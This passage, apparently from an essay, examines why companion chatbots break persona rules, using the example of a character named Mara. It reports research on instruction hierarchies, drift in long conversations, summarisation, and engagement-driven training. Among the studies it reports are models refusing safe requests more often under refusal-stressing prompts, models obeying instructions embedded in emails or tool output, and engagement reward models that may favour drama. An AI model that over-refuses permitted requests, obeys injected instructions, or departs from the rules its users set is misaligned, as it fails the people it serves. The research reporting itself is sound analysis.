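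OpenAI trains its models on these principles and acknowledges that the models do not yet follow them fully. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested several of the company's models on 596 short conversations. In one, the developer's message allows only one haiku per reply, and the user asks for three. GPT-4o complied with the Spec in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The test covers the whole Spec, not just the ranking, and GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, also graded the replies.

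The Spec applies only to OpenAI's models, and many companion apps use others. Most other models have no separate developer level, so the company's instructions go into a message labelled "system". "System" has this meaning in the experiments below.

### Where Mara's rule stands

Under the Spec, an instruction's rank depends on which message contains it, not on who wrote it. Although Sam wrote the rule, the app usually determines which message it goes in.

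Suppose Sam later writes, "Your phone keeps lighting up. Is that Daniel again?" Sam has hinted at a rival without asking for one. An explicit request would be, "In tonight's scene, confess that you love Daniel."

| Where the app puts the rule | Rank | After the question | After the open request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer message | Above Sam's messages | The rule holds | The rule holds, at least on a literal reading |
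| Earlier user message | Equal to Sam's messages | The rule should hold | The request replaces the rule |
| Memory sent as tool output or a quotation | None | The rule is only information | The request prevails |
| Promise that Mara made in the chat | None | The promise is only information | The request prevails |

The rule has the most protection in the developer message. But there, what Sam typed into the form on the first day outranks what he types today, so on a literal reading he cannot change his own story without editing the form. However, the Spec also tells the model to consider an instruction's purpose. The company presumably passes on persona text to give Sam the story he wants, which is a good reason to let him change it.

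Sam's rule can also conflict with an instruction of equal rank. If the company requests "emotional twists" in its part of the same message, the Spec does not rank either sentence above the other, and the model has to infer the purpose of the whole message. If the company requests twists in a separate developer message at the end of the prompt, the later message prevails where the two conflict, so the model could break Sam's rule by writing an affair and still follow the Spec's ranking.

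When the rule is in an earlier user message, the question about Daniel doesn't contradict it. "Tell me the truth about Daniel" is harder to interpret, because Sam may want either reassurance or a confession. The advice to assume that earlier context still applies favours reassurance.

A retrieved memory may have no authority, but the model can still use it as information, much as it would use a fact from a web page. The company can also give memories authority with a sentence in the developer message, such as "Treat the stored notes as binding." That sentence would give an old joke about Daniel as much added authority as the rule. In October 2025, OpenAI clarified that a model may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority if this fits the user's intent, so a memory's status may be uncertain even without such a sentence. If the app pastes memories into the developer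 message as plain text, they have the same authority as the developer's instructions.

Sam's wording adds another uncertainty because "Mara is faithful to me" is a description, and the Spec ranks instructions. The sentence becomes binding only because the company also tells the model to play Mara as described.

### Preferences that beat the ranking

Several experiments have tested how well models follow such a ranking. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models 1,200 prompts, each with a task and two incompatible instructions. For instance, the system message asked for at least ten sentences, while the user asked for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than five.

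The models followed a single instruction 75 to 91% of the time when nothing conflicted with it. When the user contradicted the system message, they followed the system message in only 10 to 46% of replies, depending on the model. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" often helped, but the best result, from GPT-4o, was only 64%. Some of the replies that didn't follow the system message didn't follow the user's instruction either.

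The models also had preferences of their own. To measure them, Geng and colleagues put both instructions in the user's message, tried them in both orders, and calculated:

Bias = (R₁ − R₂) / (R₁ + R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are how often the model followed each instruction. A bias of 0 means no preference, and 1 or −1 means the model always followed the same instruction. The bias was often stronger than 0.5, meaning the model followed one instruction more than three times as often as the other. All six models preferred lowercase to capitals, more sentences to fewer, and leaving out certain words to including them. They often kept to these preferences even when the system message asked for the opposite.

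This is the closest these tests come to showing a genre convention override a rule, because a habit from training helped decide the outcome regardless of how the instructions ranked. But each habit also matched an instruction in the prompt, such as a request for lowercase, whereas nobody in Mara's case has asked for an affair.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether models respond to the kinds of authority that people describe in ordinary text. They put both instructions in the user's message and attributed one to a chief executive and the other to an intern, or one to the journal *Nature* and the other to a personal blog, or one to a majority and the other to a minority. These are the results for three models, counting only replies that followed exactly one instruction:

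| Model | System over user | Chief executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14% | 54% | 57% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24% | 32% | 37% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 70% | 73% | 78% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social cues, which models probably learn in pretraining, affect models more than system and user labels do. But each instruction appeared equally often on either side of the cue, so a model that ignored the cue would score about 50%. Compared with that baseline, only the majority cue clearly worked on all three models, and Claude followed the intern's instructions more often than the chief executive's.

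Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, used 120,000 prompts of the same kind to estimate how much each instruction raised or lowered the score of the first word in the answer of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. In 26% of the conflicts between system and user, the two instructions pushed the score in opposite directions, which Zeng treats as a sign that the model had detected the conflict. The system's instruction prevailed in only 11% of those cases. In conflicts between a majority and a minority, the instructions pushed in opposite directions less often, in 16% of cases, but the majority prevailed in 72% of those.

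So the model can detect a conflict and still follow the lower-ranked instruction. Zeng tried to correct this by altering the model's internal activity, using the difference between its average state in majority conflicts and in system–user conflicts. In a test with one question, this shortened the answers whether the system or the user had asked for brevity, so it didn't make the model favour the system's instruction.

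### When a higher rank weakens a rule

A rule in the system message might fail because the system label has no effect on the model, or because the user's message comes later and contains the task. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, isolated the label's effect by testing the same pairs of instructions twice, once with the first instruction in the system message and the second in the user's message, and once with both in the user's message. The difference in how often the model followed the first instruction measures the effect of the label.

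They used 41 conflicts over matters such as language, formatting, tense and tone. Each of the eight models followed an instruction at least 94% of the time when it had no rival. In conflicts, compliance with the system message ranged from 10 to 96%, and the models fell into three groups:

| Effect of moving the instruction to the system message | Models |
|---|---|
| Followed more often | Gemma-4-31B (+45 points), gpt-oss-20b (+20), Gemma-4-E4B (+19) |
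| Little change | Gemma-3-27B (+2), Gemma-4-E2B (−3) |
| Followed less often | Qwen2.5-7B (−15) and two Llama models (−26 and −29) |

The models in the last row followed a rule more reliably when it was in the user's message than when it was in the system message, which is supposed to take priority. If an app ran Mara on Llama-3.1-8B, moving Sam's rule to the system message to protect it might weaken it. Gemma-3-27B has no separate system role. Its standard prompt format joins the system text to the user's message, which probably explains why the label made no difference.

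Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message least often, so Balp-Straffon and colleagues examined its internal activity just before it began to reply. A simple classifier given this activity predicted with 97% accuracy which instruction the model would follow. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the prompt reached 80%, so the activity carries additional information about the outcome.

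For each of four conflicts, such as whether to use bulleted or numbered lists, they then found the direction in which the model's activity differed when it followed the system message. Adding the average of these four directions to the activity in a middle layer raised compliance from 0.132 to 0.530. These figures exclude garbled text, because 98% of the outputs under one other setting were repetitive loops.

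The average direction worked much better than any of the four on its own, but it left some cases almost unchanged, such as one of the two versions of the conflict over tense. A model's failure to obey the system message can therefore be partly reversed without retraining. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, which a company running an open model has but Sam does not. No one has yet tried it on rules about what happens in a story.

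### Results for newer models

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 models and settings, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When system and user instructions conflicted, the average model followed the system's rule 84.6% of the time. GPT 5.4 did so 98.3% of the time, and one large Qwen model did so 60.4% of the time.

These rates are much higher than those in *Control Illusion*, but the tests are not equivalent. When the rule here was a prohibition, a model could usually pass by declining the user's request. A companion that did the same would follow the rule but might spoil the scene.

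Rules about permitted topics and attitudes, such as staying on one subject or not mentioning a competitor, had the highest average compliance, at 93.8%. They resemble Mara's rule more than a demand for capital letters does, because compliance depends on the meaning of the reply. Compliance with a rule against using any tools was only 53%, so compliance with one kind of rule may be a poor predictor of compliance with another.

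McCauley and colleagues also compared direct requests to break a rule with indirect requests that could lead the model to break it. For a rule banning the word "example", a direct request was to say the word, and an indirect one was to give "a couple of examples". Sam's question about the phone is more like the indirect request. Average compliance with the rules was 85.8% for direct requests and 83.1% for indirect ones. The gap was larger for some models, including Grok 4.20, whose compliance fell from 96.3% to 86.3%.

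Firmer wording raised compliance on a set of direct requests from 78.3% with a plain rule to 93.2% with an added instruction to ignore attempts to override it. A stricter version that also prescribed the exact refusal scored 85.0%. Models had to give that refusal to pass, so the lower score does not mean they broke the original rule more often. Sam could try adding a similar instruction to the second version's, such as "This stays true even if later messages suggest otherwise."

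The benchmark also tests instructions that should have no authority, such as one inside an email that the user has asked the model to summarise. Models ignored these instructions 69.6% of the time on average, but only 49.8% when the instruction concerned the form of the reply, such as its language.

This matters for memories because some apps may send them to the model as similar retrieved text. A note that Mara has no other partner might influence the reply more than its rank suggests, and so might a mistaken note that she is seeing Daniel. The strongest models made few such errors, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed none of these instructions. Developers who use a model like that and want it to follow the rule have more reason to put the rule in a higher-ranked message.

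### Training models to reason about rank

In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained models to work out which instruction ranks higher before answering. They started with 7,192 examples in which the system message set a rule that a program could check. For half, Claude 4 Sonnet rewrote the user's message to conflict with the rule. In one example, the system message required at least eight highlighted sections in a plan for a healthy meal, and the rewritten user message asked for the plan without special formatting.

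The model wrote out its reasoning and then an answer. A program checked whether the answer had followed the system's rule, and the training procedure rewarded the model if it had. These are the models' scores on a separate test of conflicts:

| Model | Reasoning only | Reasoning with a reminder of the ranking | After training, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32% | 34% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 46% | 63% |
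| Qwen3-14B | 41% | 48% | 66% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71% | 91% | 93% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20% | 20% | 38% |

The reminder was an instruction to think about how the two messages were related and to follow the system message if they conflicted. On the largest model, the reminder alone added 20 points, and training added less than two more. On the smaller models, most of the gain came from training, which lowered their scores in mathematics and general knowledge by a fraction of a point at most.

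The training works on conflicts the model can find by comparing two messages. If Sam asks Mara to confess, the model can compare his request with the rule. If he only asks who is texting her, the model may correctly find no conflict and then write the confession anyway.

### A genre convention has no rank

An instruction hierarchy settles conflicts between pieces of text, but a genre convention is a learned tendency that need not appear anywhere in the prompt. Under the Spec, the rule should still bind, because nothing has replaced it and the model should follow every instruction that applies. But ranking the rule above Sam's question doesn't make an affair a less familiar way to continue the scene. In the terms Zhang and colleagues used for ANIMASK, a higher rank might strengthen the persona's call without changing the model's willingness.

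Most of the tests used rules about formatting, length or word choice, because a program can check those reliably, and nearly all used a single user request. They show that models don't always follow a highly ranked rule, and that some models follow a rule less reliably when it is ranked higher. They don't show how often a model would break a rule about fidelity, or whether moving that rule up the ranking would prevent an affair that nobody had requested.

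Training models to obey the top level more strictly could still help with learned tendencies, since a model that follows instructions more closely in general may be less likely to fall back on a familiar plot. The training by Zheng and colleagues also made models better at following unusual instructions when there was no conflict, raising Qwen3-4B's score on one test from 30% to 46%. In *Control Illusion*, the two GPT models kept to the ranking best, and Geng and colleagues think this is because OpenAI had trained them on it. If so, training can help a model follow an instruction that goes against its preferences, though only some of the time.

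A company could also address the conflict directly in its top-ranked message, with a line such as "If a common plot would contradict the character's description, keep to the description." This would cover Mara's case without mentioning an affair. Firmer wording helped in *IH-BENCHMARK*, so the approach is worth trying, but no known study has tested it on stories.

Such an instruction could also make a character too cautious. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested how 13 models responded to safe and unsafe requests under different system messages. They separated a model's ability to tell the two apart from its general readiness to refuse:

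d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes better between safe and unsafe requests, and a lower c means it refuses more of both.

All 13 models refused more readily when the system message stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. The average c, the threshold for refusing, was 0.30 in the first case and 0.55 in the second. The messages had much smaller effects on d′, a measure of how well the models distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones, which stayed near 2.35. At that d′, the change in c corresponds to refusing 81% of unsafe requests instead of 73%, and 7% of safe ones instead of 4%. The evidence is stronger for the ten open models because the three proprietary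 ones answered only about 30 requests each.

If rules about fidelity have a similar effect, a firmer rule at the top of the prompt would prevent some confessions. It might also make Mara avoid talking about Daniel when he is only her brother.

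## How rules lose force as a conversation grows

Most tests of instruction rank use a single request from the user, but Sam may talk to Mara for months. A rule that works on the first evening can have less effect by the hundredth. Researchers use *drift* to mean a gradual movement away from the persona text over a conversation.

Three processes could make Mara break a promise she used to keep. The app may cut the promise from the context window or leave it out of a summary. The promise may stay in the window while the model gives it less attention. Or the model may continue a pattern set by Mara's earlier replies. Sam would see the same broken promise in each case, but the remedies differ.

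### When the rule drops out of the window

Suppose Sam left fidelity out of Mara's description. Instead, on their third evening, he asked her to promise that there would never be anyone else, and she did. The promise exists only in the chat history, which some apps shorten by cutting the oldest messages. Other systems, especially coding agents, replace old messages with a summary, a step that engineers call *compaction*. According to *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), it starts when

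ℓ(H) ≥ α × L

Here ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L is the maximum number of tokens the model can take, and α is the fraction of L that triggers the summary. If L is 64,000 and α is 0.8, compaction would start at 51,200 tokens, or after about 200 messages of 250 tokens each.

Whether text survives a long conversation depends on where it is. The coding agent in *FrogNano* (2026) always keeps its system messages word for word. If the rest is too long to summarise, the agent removes the oldest exchanges before summarising. A companion app that worked this way would keep a rule in the system message, but might lose a promise made on the third evening before the summary was written.

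A promise that reaches the summariser can still be left out of the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 instructions from coding conversations that people had confirmed were still in force at compaction. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each one survived in the next summary and found only three that the summary contradicted, so omission is the greater danger. For example, "Sam and Mara have grown close, and he often asks about her colleague Daniel" contradicts nothing Mara promised, but a model given only this sentence has no indication that she should stay faithful.

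Repeated summaries add to the risk because each one is made from the last. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must remember a growing series of coin tosses. If its summaries have a fixed maximum length, it will eventually lose some of the results. A single promise is easier to keep because it can be carried forward indefinitely, but only if every summary includes it. If each summary had a 95% chance of including it, the promise would have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of surviving ten summaries.

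### When the rule stays but gets less attention

A rule that the app sends every time still has to compete with a growing amount of other text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* by having two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, an early open model from Meta, talk to each other under different instructions. For example, one might have to reply in French and the other with lots of joy. After eight rounds, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, and had a program score how well the answer followed the instruction.

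Researchers wrote 100 instructions and ran 200 conversations between chatbots given random pairs of them. On average, a chatbot's score for following its own instruction fell substantially within eight rounds. The chatbot also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it had never seen and could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

Li and colleagues suspected that the instruction was receiving less attention. They measured its share as

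π = α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ

where each α is the share of attention that one of the instruction's n tokens receives while the model computes the next token. The shares of all the tokens in the window add up to 1. If attention were spread evenly, a 100-token persona text would get 10% of it in a window of 1,000 tokens and 1% in a window of 10,000.

The actual decline was less smooth. In the part of a smaller LLaMA2 model that the researchers plotted, π stayed almost level while the chatbot wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies, after the partner had spoken. A possible explanation, based on a simplified mathematical model, is that text the chatbot generates stays close to the instruction in the language model's internal representation, whereas text from someone else can introduce something new. If this is right, Sam's messages weaken the rule more than Mara's replies do.

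Li and colleagues call the decline *attention decay*. They proposed it as the cause of drift, but they showed only that the two occur together, and they measured them in models of different sizes.

Their remedy, *split-softmax*, makes the model pay more attention to the instruction without any retraining. It raises the instruction's share from π to πᵏ, where k is a number between 0 and 1, and adjusts the share of every token to match:

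α′ = α × πᵏ / π for tokens in the instruction

α′ = α × (1 − πᵏ) / (1 − π) for all other tokens

Suppose Mara's persona text gets 4% of the attention. With k = 0.5, its share rises to √0.04, or 20%, so each of its tokens gets five times as much attention. The share of everything else falls from 96% to 80%. A smaller k has a stronger effect, and k = 1 changes nothing.

In conversations of 16 turns, split-softmax helped the chatbot keep to its instructions. It also lowered the chatbot's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the score fell further as the researchers applied split-softmax more strongly. They compared it with repeating the instruction and with a method that exaggerates the instruction's effect on each word. For the same loss on MMLU, split-softmax kept the chatbot at least as stable as either alternative, although repetition worked better late in the conversation.

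This shows that extra attention can help a model follow an instruction, but it does not prove that a loss of attention caused the drift, because a remedy can work without removing the cause. Split-softmax would also strengthen the whole opening block, including any request from the company for "emotional twists". Sam could not use it, because it requires access to the model's internal workings.

Small models from later years also obey a smaller share of their rules as a conversation grows. In *StateWise* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B obeyed 88.7% of the rules in force at the first turn and 65.3% of those in force at the eighth. Some rules changed during the conversation, so length may not explain the whole decline.

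### A hundred rounds in character

Eight rounds is a short conversation with an AI companion. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested seven models over more than 100 rounds. The models, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, played eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat and Michael Scott from *The Office*.

Each character had two kinds of conversation. In *persona-directed* ones, the user asked about the character, for instance their favourite book. In *goal-oriented* ones, the user wanted practical help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and added test questions there. Another model scored the answers, and its scores agreed reasonably well with a human's (kappa = 0.65).

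| Measure | Persona-directed conversations | Goal-oriented conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, style and staying in character | Fell | Fell more |
| Quality of answers to questions about the character | Fell | Fell about as much |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Rose | Did not rise |

The longest conversations were 60,000 to 110,000 tokens, well within every model's context window, so no earlier text had dropped out of it. The difference between the two kinds of conversation also remained when the researchers controlled for length in tokens. Larger models lost less of the persona than smaller ones, but even the largest lost some.

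Sam and Mara mostly talk about themselves and their relationship, so their chats are closer to the persona-directed conversations. Length alone may therefore do less harm to a companion than to a tutor or an office assistant who has to stay in character. But Sam may also ask Mara for help with a cover letter, and the second row of the table suggests that talking about a character does not protect everything. The test users asked questions from a fixed list, whereas Sam reacts to what Mara says and can build a jealous scene out of it.

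As the conversations went on, the characters became more like the same model with no persona. Their scores on a personality test moved towards the plain model's, and the number of word patterns that distinguished them from it fell by 41%. After 102 rounds, Lestat answered a question about crack cocaine by saying he was "programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant."

This kind of drift returns a character to the model's default behavior. Models trained as general assistants tend to be cautious by default, so Mara would probably become blander rather than unfaithful. The drift would lead to an affair only if the model would write one in the same scene without any persona text. That may be more likely after a jealous question, or with a model trained on dramatic role-play.

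### How one flirtation leads to another

Suppose Mara mentions that Daniel has a lovely laugh, and Sam lets it pass. Mara has broken no rule, but the app now sends her remark to the model with every message, so each new reply has to continue a conversation in which she notices Daniel's laugh.

As an invented example, say that the chance of a flirtatious remark about Daniel starts at 1% per reply, and that each one Sam leaves in the chat triples the odds of another:

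| Remarks left in the chat | Chance of another in the next reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 45% |

The rule about fidelity is the same in every row. If Sam deletes the first remark, the chance goes back to 1%.

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured this kind of persistence for three other behaviours: factual errors, refusals, and telling users what they seem to want to hear. They gave three open models series of questions and recorded whether the behaviour occurred in each answer. From these records they calculated

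trace = P(yes after yes) + P(no after no)

"Yes" means the behaviour occurred. If the previous answer makes no difference, the two probabilities add up to 1, and a higher sum means the models tend to repeat themselves. The average sum was 1.31, with about 1.6 for refusals and about 1.1 for factual errors. On one set of risky questions, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal but only 33% after an answer.

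These numbers may exaggerate the effect of history. The researchers placed similar questions one after another, and a model may refuse two similar questions for the same reason, whatever it did before. When they shuffled the questions, the effect weakened. This may be because changing the subject breaks the pattern, or because neighbouring questions then had less in common.

Persistence can also work in Sam's favour, because Mara's faithful replies set a pattern too, at least until the first remark about Daniel.

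Mara may also invent facts and then stick to them. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had pairs of chatbots discuss 36 personal themes, such as regrets, friendship and family. After every 12 themes, the chatbots filled in psychological questionnaires covering 40 measures. Llama 3.1 8B showed no detectable change on 23 of the 40, compared with only 6 for the 70B version and 7 for the 405B version.

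The small models often replied that they were an AI, or explained the theme in general terms. The larger ones made up life stories, which Choi and colleagues suggest the models then treated as facts about themselves. Written personas did not always make models more stable. GPT-4o stayed stable on 5 measures without a persona and on 2 or 6 with one, depending on the type of persona. Llama 405B's count rose from 7 to 10 or 16.

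This seems to contradict what Luz de Araujo and colleagues found, which is that larger models drift less. But they measured how well a model kept to a famous character, whereas Choi and colleagues gave the models no character in their main experiment. A larger model may be better both at playing Mara as Sam described her and at building on Daniel, whom it made up last week.

A model does not always follow a later correction. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a user revised a price several times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ended up reporting an old one. Its earlier replies still contained the outdated prices, which competed with the new one. If Sam writes "You and Daniel are just friends" but leaves Mara's flirtatious lines in the chat, the model's input contains both versions.

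Changing the subject may help a little. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) compared conversations that had been personal for a while with others that had stayed superficial. In one of the personal conversations, a user mentioned a panic attack and later said only that they needed to find the instructions for a school project. The model still advised them to stop if searching brought on another attack. Such effects continued after the personal part of the conversation ended but weakened over the next few turns.

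### What long conversations settle into

If a model builds on its own replies for long enough, its conversations may settle into the same set of behaviours whatever the topic. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) call such a set an *attractor*. They cite a case Anthropic reported in 2025, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely and more than 90% of their conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols.

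Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations started out alike but ended with style and content typical of that model. When two different models debated, their end points were on average 24% closer together than when each debated itself. On a scale where 0 is a model's usual end point and 1 is its partner's, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved to 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano to 0.67.

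Each debater also had an instruction to support or oppose a statement, which is a little like a rule about a character. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to become more neutral, and some GPT debaters told to oppose the statement came to support it. Grok 4.1 kept a strong position throughout. Each debater's partner kept arguing for the other side, so the shifts were not due to the conversation's length alone.

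Sam is Mara's partner in this sense, though no one has measured how strongly a human user influences a companion. Sam's suspicions may shape Mara more if she runs on a model as pliable as GPT-4.1 nano than if she runs on one like Claude Haiku.

Another experiment, *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), compared real conversations with meaningless text of the same length. The researchers collected 57 long sessions in which people had worked with AI agents, mostly on software. They copied a session at some point and asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, so that the question could not affect the original. A model might say in a new chat that it has no favourite programming language, but answer "Python" after a long session.

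A judge model scored from 0 to 3 how much each answer sounded like the usual assistant. The researchers then calculated

drift = score after meaningless text − score after the real session

In the most closely studied session, 17 of 23 models changed by at least 0.3 points. Since the meaningless text was just as long, the content must have caused the difference. Real text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect.

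Across all sessions, the drift was present at the first point tested and then declined slightly. It also persisted through compaction, with an average change of only −0.03 points after 169 summaries. An app could therefore lose Mara's promise in a summary but keep the flirtatious tone. The size of the drift is uncertain because judges from five model families disagreed on whether the average was above or below zero, though they broadly agreed on which models drifted more.

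In *ContextEcho*, models drifted away from their usual assistant manner, whereas the characters in *Persistent Personas?* drifted towards it, so a pull towards the default cannot explain both. One possibility is that a model comes to sound like the text already in its context window. A hundred practical questions resemble ordinary assistant work, while the coding sessions contained confident, informal replies, many of them by Claude. If this explanation is right, the content of what Mara and Sam have been writing would matter more than its length.

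Researchers could test a companion the same way, by asking the question about Daniel after a month of Sam's chats, after equally long chats about gardening, and after Sam's chats with the flirtatious lines removed. If length weakens the rule, the companion should fail about as often after the gardening chats as after Sam's original ones. If precedent weakens it, removing those few flirtatious lines should restore most of the faithfulness.

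### How a model can state a rule and still break it

These reports of drift don't necessarily contradict ANIMASK, where Zhang and colleagues found that characters could describe their personas accurately throughout a story. Describing a persona and acting on it are different tasks, and several experiments have found a gap between them.

In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had five models play students with different levels of ADHD symptoms in nine-turn conversations. At three points, the simulated student filled in a questionnaire about itself. Three of the five models also acted as observers and rated the symptoms the student showed, without seeing its instructions. For students with strong symptoms, the self-ratings changed by 0.1 points on a 36-point scale, while the observers' ratings fell by 4.0. When the conversation partner kept asking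 about relevant situations, such as lectures and homework, the observers' ratings fell by only 0.1.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the students may have had fewer occasions to show their symptoms once the conversation moved on. Similarly, an evening spent discussing dinner gives Mara no chance to be faithful or unfaithful, so a lower persona score would not mean that she had broken a rule. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) found in 1,200 similar conversations that reminders help with this kind of drift but do not eliminate it.

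Models can break rules that they still recall. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), models developed ideas under a written brief while the user pressed them for changes. When asked at the end, they restated the brief with 97.3% accuracy, including in conversations where they had broken it. Similarly, in *Hy-MultiTurn*, Grok 4.5 recalled that the user had a cat and that lilies are poisonous to cats, but still recommended other flowers that are poisonous to cats.

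A rule may be easier for a model to apply when the user's message shares words with it. "Do you have another partner, Mara?" does, so attention can easily connect the two, and the answer is already in the prompt. When Daniel arrives soaked from the rain and Sam writes only "You hand him a towel", nothing in the message resembles the rule. The model has to work out that the rule affects how Mara behaves towards Daniel. Even then, the rule is only one influence on the next word, alongside Mara's earlier remarks about his laugh and the scenes in fiction that begin the same way.

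This kind of failure can happen within a few turns. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, 314 conversations drifted while the user was pressing for changes, 72% of them by the second turn and 95% by the third.

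## What training for role-play and engagement changes

Most of the experiments so far used general-purpose models, which tend to write cautious stories after post-training. Mara may run on a model that has also had *role-play fine-tuning*, meaning post-training on character dialogue or on users' reactions to it. This training can change both what the model writes by default and how closely it follows the persona text.

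Developers train companion models on novels, role-play conversations, and records of how users reacted to replies. From the novels and conversations, a model learns to imitate characters, and from the reactions it learns to write more of what people responded to. Neither kind of training teaches it to obey a user's rule unless the examples or the reaction scores take the persona text into account.

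The character app Chai used a chatbot based on GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, that had been fine-tuned on literature. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports that training on ordinary conversations made a chatbot bland and that training on novels made it more captivating, but gives no figures. A developer who chooses novels because everyday talk is dull probably also adds more affairs and feuds to the training data. *Story Imprinting* showed that fine-tuning on stories can pass on characters' habits, but no known study has measured how Chai's novels changed its characters' plots.

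### Why drama might pay

Companies also train models to increase *engagement*, which is how often and how much people use an app. Suppose Sam says goodnight, and Mara could answer either "Sleep well" or "Before you go, I have to tell you something about Daniel." Sam would go to bed after the first reply but almost certainly write back after the second. A program that counts replies would score the confession higher, and a model trained on those scores would confess more often, even if nobody at the company intended it to write about affairs.

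But Sam might argue with Mara for an hour and then delete the app. Whether training for engagement favors drama depends on what the company measures and over what period.

In Chai's experiment, Irvine and colleagues took 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot's reply, and labelled the reply as good if, for example, the user went on to send more messages or did not ask for another version. They then trained a *reward model*, a second model that scores replies, to predict these labels. For each message from a user, the chatbot wrote four drafts and the app sent the one with the highest score. The chatbot's own weights did not change.

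Choosing among drafts can make a rare event much more common. As an invented example, suppose 2% of Mara's drafts contain a confession and the reward model always scores a confession highest. The chance that Sam sees one is then

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%

With 16 drafts, it would be about 28%. If the reward model always scored confessions lowest, Sam would see one only when all four drafts contained one, which would happen less than once in a million replies.

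Irvine and colleagues report that their method lengthened conversations by up to 70%, but the largest gain in any single live test was 54%. The 70% figure may combine a 51% gain from a reward model with four drafts and a further 14% gain from writing 16 drafts.

They also followed new users for thirty days, comparing three reward models with no reward model at all:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
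|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most also brought back the fewest users, so a line that keeps Sam talking tonight won't necessarily bring him back next month. The second row also suggests how engagement training could protect a rule. If Sam regenerates a confession because it contradicts the rule he wrote, the system counts that against the confession, but if he stays and argues, the system counts that in its favour.

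However, Chai's reward model was unlikely to detect when a reply broke a user's rules. It scored each reply using the last 256 tokens of the conversation, and the researchers do not list the persona text as part of its input. It could learn that users disliked a certain kind of reply, but not that a reply contradicted Mara's description. The researchers measured neither drama nor obedience to rules, so the experiment shows that selecting for engagement has a strong effect, but not which plots it favours.

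### What brings users back

In *Unveiling the Secrets of Engaging Conversations*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) looked for the qualities that distinguish models users return to. They compared models on a public role-play platform in 2023 and found 53 pairs in which one model kept more of its new users than the other on at least six days of a week-long test. They then measured nine qualities in 1,000 conversations from each model.

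Five of the nine features were associated with higher retention. The length of the character's turns had the strongest association. The others were descriptions of actions and surroundings, repetition from one turn to the next, the expression of personal feelings and opinions, and consistency with the character's personality. Consistency with facts about the character, varied vocabulary, empathy and taking the initiative made no detectable difference.

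Mara's rule covers both her personality ("faithful") and a fact about her life ("has no other partner"). The test of facts was also weaker than the test of personality. GPT-4 judged five-turn excerpts, and only 14% of them touched on the character's facts, compared with 88% for personality. The factual errors that Zhang and colleagues saw were often minor, and users seemed to enjoy new details that the description had left open. These findings give little evidence of how users would react to an affair.

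These are correlations, and the researchers examined each quality separately. Longer replies have more room for descriptions and feelings, for instance, so it is unclear whether users were responding to the length, the descriptions or the feelings. The nine qualities did not include conflict or drama. But the result for personality suggests that a company seeking engagement has a commercial reason to keep characters consistent.

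### How Meta trained fifteen versions

Meta, which lets people create and share AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, has published a much fuller account. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters, based on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. Meta tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight by spring 2025. Its stated goal was to increase engagement.

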